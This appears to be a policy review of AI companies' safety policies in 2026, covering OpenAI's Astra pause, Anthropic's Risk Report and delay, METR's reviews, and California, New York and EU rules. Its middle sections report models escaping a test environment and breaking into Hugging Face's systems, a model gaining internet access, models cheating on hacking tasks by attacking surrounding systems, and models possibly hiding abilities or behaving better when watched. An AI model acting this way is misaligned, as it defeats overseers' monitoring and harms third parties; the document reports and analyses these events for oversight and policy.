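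A reader who commented under Mowshowitz's post no longer took anything Anthropic said at face value, but was distressed that people were punishing it for breaking its safety promises more than they punished OpenAI for, in the reader's view, laughing at the idea of safety. If a company is punished more for breaking a promise than it would have been for never making one, its competitors may decide to promise as little as possible. But people have little reason to trust the next promise from a company that can break them without penalty. Karnofsky wanted people to judge changes to the policy on their merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment was bad. That would make it easier for Anthropic to correct its mistakes, but would also remove most of the penalty that had made the old policy hard to abandon.

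## What happened when models reached the thresholds in 2026?

In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that one of its models had reached the highest danger level in its safety framework, and it paused some work on the model. Anthropic, which six months earlier had dropped its commitment to pause, said in August that it did not need to pause, but it delayed its next model in November. Both companies had several reasons to slow down, and their policies explain only part of what they did.

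### OpenAI's three announcements

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reached the Critical level for hacking if it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reached that level if it could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level, and it told the public the next day.

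OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, such as isolated test environments, limited network access and better protection for the model's weights. It also began monitoring Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model worked as an agent, including during training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that no leading AI company had before committed to slowing one of its own models because of the model's hacking abilities.

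OpenAI disclosed more on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers tested the safeguards on smaller runs. Many Astra jobs also remained paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, and it was moving safety research first. OpenAI also said it would revise its Preparedness Framework because it wanted a broader approach.

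On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than OpenAI's previous model and also used two flaws that nobody had reported. In other trials it took control of a computer whose browser had opened a single file, and it combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

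Companies can get much better evidence about cyberattacks than about biological weapons, because they can let a model attack their own computers but can't have it make a pathogen to see whether it works. OpenAI could therefore move from "cannot rule out" to a definite answer in under four weeks, while Anthropic had spent more than a year unable to settle whether its models passed its first weapons threshold.

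### Did OpenAI follow its framework?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required adequate safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it. Fortune (2026) described this as a commitment to pause development while the company worked out further safeguards.

OpenAI let some training and testing of Astra continue where it judged that the new security rules were already met. On a strict reading of Fortune's description of the rule, the company should have stopped all work until it had settled on adequate safeguards, and by its own account it was still defining and implementing them on 18 August. OpenAI could reasonably answer that it had not yet established that Astra was Critical, so it was acting earlier than it had to. It could also argue that the rule was meant to prevent unsafe development, which it could do by stopping only the unsafe parts.

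OpenAI announced the Critical rating on the same day as its judgement that Astra was safe enough to release, so the rating itself never held up the release. The earlier doubt caused the delay. METR's 2023 design was supposed to work this way, with the warning coming first and the company using the time to prepare.

It is harder to tell whether the safeguards were good enough. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for the previous model. Because some requests still got past the model's own refusals, OpenAI added other protections, including automated monitoring and tighter limits on suspicious accounts, and at first restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. But OpenAI did not specify in its announcement how many successful tricks would have been too many. Zach Stein-Perlman had complained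 in 2025 about the same omission in OpenAI's biology tests.

OpenAI made the decision internally. Under its framework, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and some AI safety organisations on testing Astra, but it did not need their approval to go ahead.

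### The threshold and the security incident

In July, during a hacking test, OpenAI models escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. Many of the measures OpenAI announced in August had more to do with the break-in than with the threshold.

| What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Stopped research models from running code or using internet tools, then let jobs resume one by one | The incident |
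| Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | The incident |
| Paused Astra work that did not meet the strictest security rules | The threshold |
| Monitored every use of Astra with tools | The threshold |
| Kept its largest reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August | OpenAI cited both |
| Restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at release | The threshold |

The timing supports this division. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), published a week before the Astra decision, quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying the break-in had forced the company to pause its own training. In the first week of August, an OpenAI engineer told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Fortune reported that OpenAI told reporters on 18 August that its new safeguards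 were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it had paused training after the incident to make its training systems more secure.

OpenAI would probably have paused for those two weeks even without its framework, but the threshold did delay parts of Astra's development and release. The length of that delay is uncertain because nobody outside OpenAI knows when it had planned to release the model. The September announcement came 25 days after the first warning, so the delay up to then was at most 25 days, and some of the work continued throughout.

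The stricter monitoring may matter for longer than the pause. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If it flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm. If they can't, they are supposed to stop the job. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. A capability threshold offers no protection in a case like that, because it takes effect only after someone recognizes what the model can do.

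Employees may have had some influence too. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause.

### Slowing down without a threshold

OpenAI paused both training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, its second pause. The company later explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. During the same period, it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated model, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Reuters reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short in tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2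 Astra, in November.

Neither decision was made because a model had crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI was now using tests of what a model would do to make decisions, although Evan Hubinger had thought in 2023 that nobody knew how to run such tests. In one set of tests, researchers gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and left a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. The previous model tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, while the first Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, yet within a month the company was holding back the next version. Good behaviour in one model evidently does not guarantee good behaviour in its successor, and a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

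OpenAI began to change its rules accordingly. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it proposed that developers should have to write a structured safety document before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a "safety case", an organised argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. Akash Wasil had wanted something similar in 2023. But OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and admitted that making them as rigorous for AI as in those industries would be difficult, because each new level of ability brings surprises.

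In November it published a fuller account of its safeguards at three stages of a model's life, which are research, use by its own staff, and public release. Models now train without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. A model needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next. The early frameworks concentrated on what a model could do and whether to release it. The new rules give more weight to what can go wrong during development, which is when the July break-in happened.

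### Anthropic's case for carrying on

On August 14, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its new 186-page Risk Report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the danger that the company's models might deliberately cause harm. It argues that the models probably cannot do much dangerous work without anyone noticing, and that their known bad tendencies are unlikely to do great harm. It calls a severe hidden tendency that affects nearly everything a model does "very unlikely", because Anthropic has not found one in earlier models, has experimented with creating such tendencies on purpose, and has examined the models themselves. Hidden tendencies that appear only in certain situations are harder to exclude, but the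 report argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

Each step partly makes up for weaknesses in the others, an advantage over a single pass mark. But several steps depend on the same assumption, that Anthropic would notice if its models were more capable or less honest than they seemed. If the models could hide their abilities well, they might also be able to get around the monitoring and behave well in the alignment tests. Anthropic listed this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

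Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *Anthropic Risk Report*, went through the mistakes that Anthropic disclosed in the report. For example, Anthropic had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production training run, and had once failed to monitor unrestricted agents that had access to sensitive resources. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, and the new policy's supporters had hoped for such candour. But the mistakes also weaken a safety argument that relies on Anthropic following its own safeguards.

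### METR's reviews

In October, METR staff reviewed the report's argument about misbehaving models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as their best guess that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the same methods would reveal a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

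This review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication or removed any part of it, but removed nothing. If METR is right, Anthropic's conclusion in August was correct because its models were still weak. That reason will stop applying as the models improve, so Anthropic would have to make its other safeguards much better before training stronger ones.

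METR then looked at automated AI research, with much more access to internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July. Readers could not check this properly because Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up its competitors. METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

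Under the first RSP, doubts like these might have forced Anthropic to either add safeguards or pause. The third RSP required a delay only if Anthropic was clearly ahead of its competitors or had strong evidence that all of them were being careful. Otherwise, Anthropic could continue even if it had crossed the threshold or was unsure whether it had.

### Anthropic's November delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about alignment from the weak models of the time, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. He changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly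 the same access as employees, but wrote that pacing did not mean halting training.

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it first wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

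Amodei's announcement resembles the promise in the first RSP. He attributed the delay to Anthropic's recent decision to hold itself to a higher standard for the next generation of models, and wrote that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. But the paragraph announcing it, which StanislavKrym (2026) reprinted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, does not mention the RSP, a threshold or a test result.

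The current RSP almost certainly did not require the delay either. Amodei described the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor would soon match it. There was also no strong evidence that every competitor had its risks under control. The RSP may have contributed indirectly to the delay, since Anthropic wrote its Risk Report and received METR's criticism because of the policy. But there is no direct evidence that it did, and the delay could easily have happened without it.

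The November delay does little to support a "yes" in Hubinger and Oliver Habryka's prediction market on whether the RSP's security rules would make Anthropic pause for at least a month. Six weeks is long enough, and security was one of Amodei's two main reasons, but he presented the delay as a new decision and not as compliance with an old rule. Anthropic had dropped the rules in question in February, and the market had already fallen to about 0% by April. Still, Hubinger was right that Anthropic might one day find its security too weak for the next model.

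### Six weeks, or two to three days?

Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thought its model slightly underestimated the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

These two claims are compatible. Amodei was comparing the delay with Anthropic's lead over its competitors. If Anthropic is three months ahead, a six-week delay halves its lead. The forecasters were asking when anyone would build dangerous AI. Anthropic delayed one training run but kept doing research, so it could start in January with better methods than it had in November. It could also use its computers for other work in the meantime.

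The 14-day waiting period could matter more. If Anthropic kept to it the whole time AI was taking over AI research, the forecasters expected it to delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. They estimated that the 60-to-90-day waiting period Amodei wanted in law would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and they depend on the group's own model of how AI speeds up research.

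Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given anything up. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining a group of models and was about to spend the time on later training stages anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause that the chief executive had announced so publicly. A third thought Anthropic would not risk losing people's trust for such a small gain. Outsiders could not settle the question without knowing the company's original schedule.

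### How safety researchers judged the slowdowns

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, considered OpenAI's August pause a good sign and a possible guide for the future. She argued that pacing meant companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they had to, rather than any fixed delay. This is close to what supporters of RSPs wanted in 2023. It is hard to decide who judges what is enough, and Freedman warned that the answer would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify alignment.

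Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who had criticised the company over GPT-5.3-Codex, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary changes of pace were "a good first step". But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions, and thought that serious preventive controls were still missing. His criticism applies even more to Anthropic's November delay than to OpenAI's August pause, because OpenAI had published the threshold in advance.

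Mowshowitz had become more worried over the summer. In *The Pacing of the Frontier* he wrote that people were right to be alarmed by what the Hugging Face incident revealed about supervision and safety culture at the leading companies. Anthropic's November measures did not reassure him either. Amodei defends building advanced AI partly as a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices push others to match them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic also pushes others to build superintelligence faster, and that this is a bad bargain if its best practices are "still woefully inadequate".

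Lifland called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but disagreed with him about how much time was needed. Amodei thought the risks could become very small with the right choices. The AI Futures Project thought this would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. It wanted a pause in AI research as soon as possible while governments tried to negotiate that agreement. It also doubted that the best way to slow down was through RSP-style rules, which block a model above some threshold until its safeguards improve. It preferred to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Computing power can be measured, whereas disputes over whether a model's safeguards are good enough are still unavoidable.

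Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on LessWrong, defended Anthropic's refusal to stop unilaterally. As an illustration, he put the chance that things go well at 80% if Anthropic gets to advanced AI first and 60% if somebody else does. Stopping would then make a good outcome less likely, even for someone who thinks a 20% chance of disaster is terrible. The conclusion depends on those two numbers. It also assumes that Anthropic's presence does not make everyone else go faster, an assumption Mowshowitz objected to.

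### Testing Karnofsky's predictions

In his February defence of the new RSP, Karnofsky doubted that a company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. OpenAI's treatment of Astra is some evidence against that view. The company had written down a threshold, found that Astra might have reached it, and paused part of its work while Anthropic carried on. OpenAI did so before it could be sure that Astra had reached the threshold, although Karnofsky had feared that the prospect of a pause would tempt companies to decide that their models were below it.

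But the slowdown was small. OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra, and the model was on the market by 11 September. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that demand was so high that the company had to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. The two-week halt in August, the September pause on OpenAI's top models and Anthropic's delay in November all had other causes. On this evidence, a policy can make a company stop for as long as it takes to install safeguards it already knows how to build. Nobody tested the case Karnofsky had worried about, which was ASL-4, where he thought Anthropic might have needed years.

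Karnofsky also thought that a company that paused before it could prove the danger would look deluded or alarmist, but that did not happen in 2026. Toner and Adler welcomed the pauses, and sceptics mainly complained that the companies were doing too little or only pretending. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning of Amodei's November announcement, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's share price is weak evidence, especially as Amodei announced several things at once, but investors did not panic.

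However, the circumstances were unusually favourable to pausing. OpenAI paused after its models had broken into another company, and it could show that Astra had found flaws in real software. Karnofsky had been thinking of risks with no comparable demonstration, such as biological weapons. By the time Anthropic announced its own delay, OpenAI had already paused twice, and employees of several companies had signed an open letter about pacing the frontier.

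His worry about competitors has held up better. OpenAI wrote that its pause had hurt it competitively and that a company holding back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It wanted all the leading companies to adopt the same thresholds. At a staff meeting in September, Altman had already raised the idea of coordinating a pause with rivals. Even while delaying his own model, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

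## Did the policies lead to the laws their supporters wanted?

By late 2026, California and the European Union had rules in force that resembled the companies' safety policies, and New York's were due to take effect in January 2027. Supporters of RSPs had hoped for laws that would stop any company whose safeguards were not ready, but neither California nor New York passed one. The European rules do include a conditional halt, but each company proposes its own risk limit.

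Many verdicts on RSPs depend on how much researchers value the policies' influence on legislation. After Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, Evan Hubinger wrote that the theory behind RSPs "heavily depends on them translating into regulation", which he now thought extremely unlikely. Holden Karnofsky said everything he had written about conditional commitments assumed they would work through government policy. If RSPs were meant to lead to regulation, Anthropic's deletion of its pause commitment matters less than whether any legislature enacted a similar requirement.

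Karnofsky pointed out that RSPs appeared when strict regulation looked about as likely as it ever had. Leading scientists had begun warning publicly about catastrophe a few months before, and a US executive order and the UK summit were about to follow. He thought anyone extrapolating from 2023 would have expected 2026 to look very different.

### What California enacted

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 followed their report. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "much narrower" than the vetoed bill and "very light-touch". The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

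*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025), the text of the law, puts the main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects its model weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day it releases a model. That rule would probably have barred Google from releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before publishing its model card.

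But SB 53 sets no threshold and requires no particular safeguard. A company could describe weak safeguards honestly, apply them, and stay within the law. If a company promises in its framework to pause and then breaks that promise, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which gives companies a reason to promise less. For a company just large enough to be covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

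SB 53 also lets a company withdraw a promise in its safety framework, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause less than eight weeks after the law took effect. The law allowed this change but probably wasn't the reason for it, since Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for a year. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 partly because it gave developers flexibility in how they implemented their safety measures.

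The company policies influenced the law. In SB 53, the legislature noted that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough. Anthropic had proposed a similar transparency law, which would have required companies to publish system cards and certify that they had followed their frameworks.

### New York's version

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have barred the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The technology industry objected, and the version that Governor Kathy Hochul approved that December required less of developers, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. An amendment then cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later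 violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Hochul signed the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, has nearly the same framework rules as California's SB 53. Companies must report serious incidents within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days. A large developer also needs a current disclosure statement to operate in New York. The statement mainly lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the company does not have to show that its models are safe.

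CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills failed and modest ones that matched industry practice became law. This fits Karnofsky's view that, in the current political climate, governments find it much easier to require what companies already do.

### Europe's conditional halt

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Its Code of Practice sets out one way to do this. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter called the Code "a voluntary tool", and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may show they comply by other means. But a company that signs the Code takes on much more than SB 53 requires.

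Measure 4.1, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a company to divide each major risk into measurable tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company must explain which safeguards each tier would need and why its criteria keep the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests underestimate the model or someone gets around the safeguards.

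Measure 4.2 then allows the company to continue developing, selling or using the model only if the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. Where necessary, it must also withhold, restrict or recall the model.

This is very close to what METR proposed in 2023. By August 2025 the Code was also influencing METR, whose *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) drew mainly on the Code and secondarily on the companies' policies.

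| | SB 53 | RAISE Act (from January 2027) | EU Code, for companies that sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company have a framework? | Yes, and publish it | Yes, and publish it | Yes, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy |
| Must it follow the framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, and check at least once a year that it has |
| Must it use particular safeguards? | No | No | Listed security measures, or others that achieve the same aims; otherwise whatever makes the risk acceptable |
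| Must it ever halt? | Only if its own framework requires it | Only if its own framework requires it | Yes, if the risk is unacceptable under criteria it has written and justified |

### Does the Code refute Karnofsky?

In February 2026 Karnofsky wrote that he did not think governments had come close to requiring "specific ambitious risk mitigations" or pauses under certain circumstances. A commenter asked whether this wasn't "literally what the EU Code of Practice requires", quoting the Code's Measure 4.2. The commenter argued that companies would use the methods of RSPs to decide whether a risk was acceptable, and that a rule written "in EU-speak" is still regulation. The commenter also asked what sort of law would have kept Anthropic from dropping its commitments if the Code had not.

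The commenter is right about what the text says on pauses. Karnofsky has a better case on ambitious safeguards, because so much depends on what level of risk a company decides is unacceptable. One company might set that level at a model that can significantly help a novice make a known pathogen, and another at a model that can help experts design a new one. The first might then have to withhold a model that the second could sell. The second would have to justify its choice to the AI Office, but the Code contains nothing like the numerical limit on risk that Siméon Campos had wanted.

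The Code could still be stricter than Anthropic's new policy when competitors are careless. Under that policy, Anthropic might go ahead with a dangerous model because of their carelessness. Measures 4.1 and 4.2 contain no such exception. A company could try to write one into its criteria, but it would then have to explain how a competitor's carelessness made its own model's risk acceptable.

It is unclear whether anyone would make a company comply. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and can now demand access to a model, require safeguards, ask a company to withdraw or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. But according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", which it had already been holding for a year.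 Outsiders can't easily tell whether these talks have changed any company's decisions.

The Office may also be too small for the job. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

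### Enforcement in California

SB 53 had a possible first test within six weeks of taking effect. A watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI denied the allegation. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that a violation could cost the company millions of dollars. Before 2026, such a dispute could only have embarrassed OpenAI, but now the attorney general, and no one else, could take the company to court over it.

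Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected that SB 53 includes no systematic way to check whether companies comply. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), ARI expected enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom's own verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough".

Ziosi and colleagues (2026) were more hopeful in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. They described SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving public bodies the power to verify companies' claims. ARI's description is closer to the text, because SB 53 gives the state incident reports and risk summaries but no power to inspect a company or test its models. Ziosi and colleagues themselves thought California needed to get better at evaluating models.

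Their report appeared in November 2026, more than ten months after SB 53 took effect, but they still described California as beginning to implement it. They thought the state had yet to settle basic questions, such as how detailed a framework must be. They valued the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policies, and noted that it had already inspired similar rules in New York and Illinois. That is a reasonable defence of SB 53, but supporters of RSPs had expected companies to do much of this experimenting through their own policies before governments legislated.

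Karnofsky overlooked an important clause in the European rules, but his pessimism still fits how governments have behaved. Measure 4.2 would be much stronger evidence against him if the AI Office had publicly used it to stop a model.

### Did RSPs crowd out a better campaign?

Oliver Habryka thought the AI safety movement had missed a better opportunity by putting its effort into RSPs. He wrote that in 2023, people who feared AI had to decide what to ask governments for. He and others wanted to tell policymakers that AI was already advancing too fast, and to limit the computing power that companies could use for training. Many others thought it was too early for that and preferred to develop tests that would show when a model had become dangerous, along with commitments about what to do then. Habryka estimated that around 60% of the movement's talent and funding went into this second approach,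 including research groups such as METR and Apollo Research.

Another commenter thought Habryka was exaggerating, because many researchers had kept working on ways to make models safer, and METR and Apollo had moved away from this strategy at least a year earlier. Someone involved in METR's hiring added that only two or three of its employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety before they joined. A critic replied by naming 14 METR staff who had been around the field for years and would probably have found another safety project. The critic's count is more relevant to Habryka's argument, since people don't need a technical research background to campaign for limits on training.

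Karnofsky accepted that political support for slowing AI was much weaker than he had hoped, and that some of the original hopes for RSPs now looked untenable. But he thought the same evidence was an even stronger argument against campaigning for an immediate pause. Habryka had claimed that governments had more appetite for direct limits than for conditional rules, but Karnofsky had seen almost no appetite for limiting the size of training runs. He said that when governments set thresholds for computing power, they used them to decide who had to report. SB 53 works this way, since a developer that passes 10²⁶ operations has to do more paperwork but can continue training.

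Habryka answered that he had never expected much support, and that support in 2026 was close to or slightly above his middle estimate from 2023. He had not thought that a short pause would achieve much by itself, but it would have made later pauses easier to get. Ideally, he would have stopped AI progress at about the level he expected it to reach in early 2027.

The fate of the state bills supports Karnofsky. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would have blocked only unreasonably dangerous releases, a much milder measure than a cap on training, and both governors refused to accept that. But politicians' support for a measure depends partly on how many experts ask for it, so these defeats don't show what governments would have done if the people who spent three years on tests and company policies had spent them pressing for direct limits. That campaign would also have needed evidence that models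 were dangerous, and some of the best evidence in 2026 came from the kind of testing that RSPs had encouraged. There is no way to test how a different division of effort would have turned out, and Habryka and Karnofsky both argued from their impressions of the political mood.

### The Joint Commitment

In the United States, the federal government chose another voluntary document, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which the White House and some of the leading AI companies released in October 2026. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) described it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. He considered it a positive step in many ways, though it left other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered. He was writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally prefers self-regulation to new laws.

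In 2023 Akash Wasil worried that a government might settle for something mild like this, while Karnofsky counted on supporters of stronger rules to persuade it to go further. Three years later, those supporters have not persuaded the federal government. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* still calls for a clear procedure by which the government could prohibit, restrict or pause the release of a dangerous model.

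The Joint Commitment could prepare the way for a federal law, as the companies' policies did for SB 53, or it could give Congress an excuse not to pass one. Because it is voluntary, it does not by itself override SB 53, which gives way to federal law and to conflicting terms in a developer's contract with a federal agency. But CSIS noted that the US government wants a federal framework that would override the states' separate rules. If Congress based that framework on the Joint Commitment and made it no stricter, the law might no longer require companies even to follow their own policies.

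## Who still defends the approach, who gave it up, and why?

By 2026, few people in this debate still thought that a company should promise, on its own and years in advance, to stop when its models reached a fixed threshold. Holden Karnofsky rejected that kind of promise but kept his confidence in Anthropic. Some critics lost confidence in Anthropic, and others stopped believing that any company would keep a voluntary promise once keeping it became expensive.

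| Person or organisation | Earlier view | Latest view | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | 2023: conditional pausing is a good compromise that could lead to law | February 2026: no unilateral promise to pause; public goals and Risk Reports instead | Unreachable targets distorted Anthropic's safety work |
| Evan Hubinger | 2023: RSPs are "pauses done right" | February 2026: people should "downweight" that plan | The laws it needed are now extremely unlikely |
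| Drake Thomas | 2023–24: counts himself among the staff who made the RSP sound too firm | Early 2026: the third version is better | Precise thresholds set years ahead worked badly |
| Dario Amodei | 2023: no training or release of dangerous models without safeguards | November 2026: against a pause, for slower development | AI is advancing faster, and the next stretch is the most dangerous |
| davidad | Voluntary slowdowns were "a nice idea in 2024" | Early 2026: racing is the right move | Slowing down alone will not lead to an international agreement |
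| Zvi Mowshowitz | 2023: shared a criticism of how METR defined RSPs | April 2026: "The experiment is over"; December 2026: Anthropic's practices are still inadequate | Anthropic dropped its promise before it had to keep it |
| Oliver Habryka | 2023: doubted that the RSP would make Anthropic pause | February 2026: "If-then commitments are dead" | No clear tests, and no company willing to be bound by them |
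| Siméon Campos and SaferAI | 2023: RSPs are "negative by default" | December 2025: twelve frameworks score a median of 18% | Many commitments are too vague to check |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2024: reportedly predicted in conversation that the RSP would fail | Early 2026: he was right to call it empty | Companies break safety promises when they become expensive |
| METR | 2023: proposed RSPs | February 2026: likes the new reports, worries about losing the tripwires | Risk assessment is not keeping up with the models |
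| Williams and Freund, of GovAI | February 2026: "rather negative" about Anthropic's rewrite | March 2026: more positive, depending on what companies do next | Honesty is better than a promise nobody will keep |

### Defending the policy without the pause

Karnofsky gave up only part of the approach. He no longer wants one company to bind itself to pause, but he still seems to think that dangerous abilities are a sensible trigger for a pause that everyone joins. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that, with hindsight, a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at about the point where the original RSP implied a pause. He argued that the early pause would have prevented a lot of useful alignment research and done almost nothing to make a catastrophe less likely. In 2023 he had written that if everyone shared his views there would be a global pause, so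 on timing he has moved towards METR's original design.

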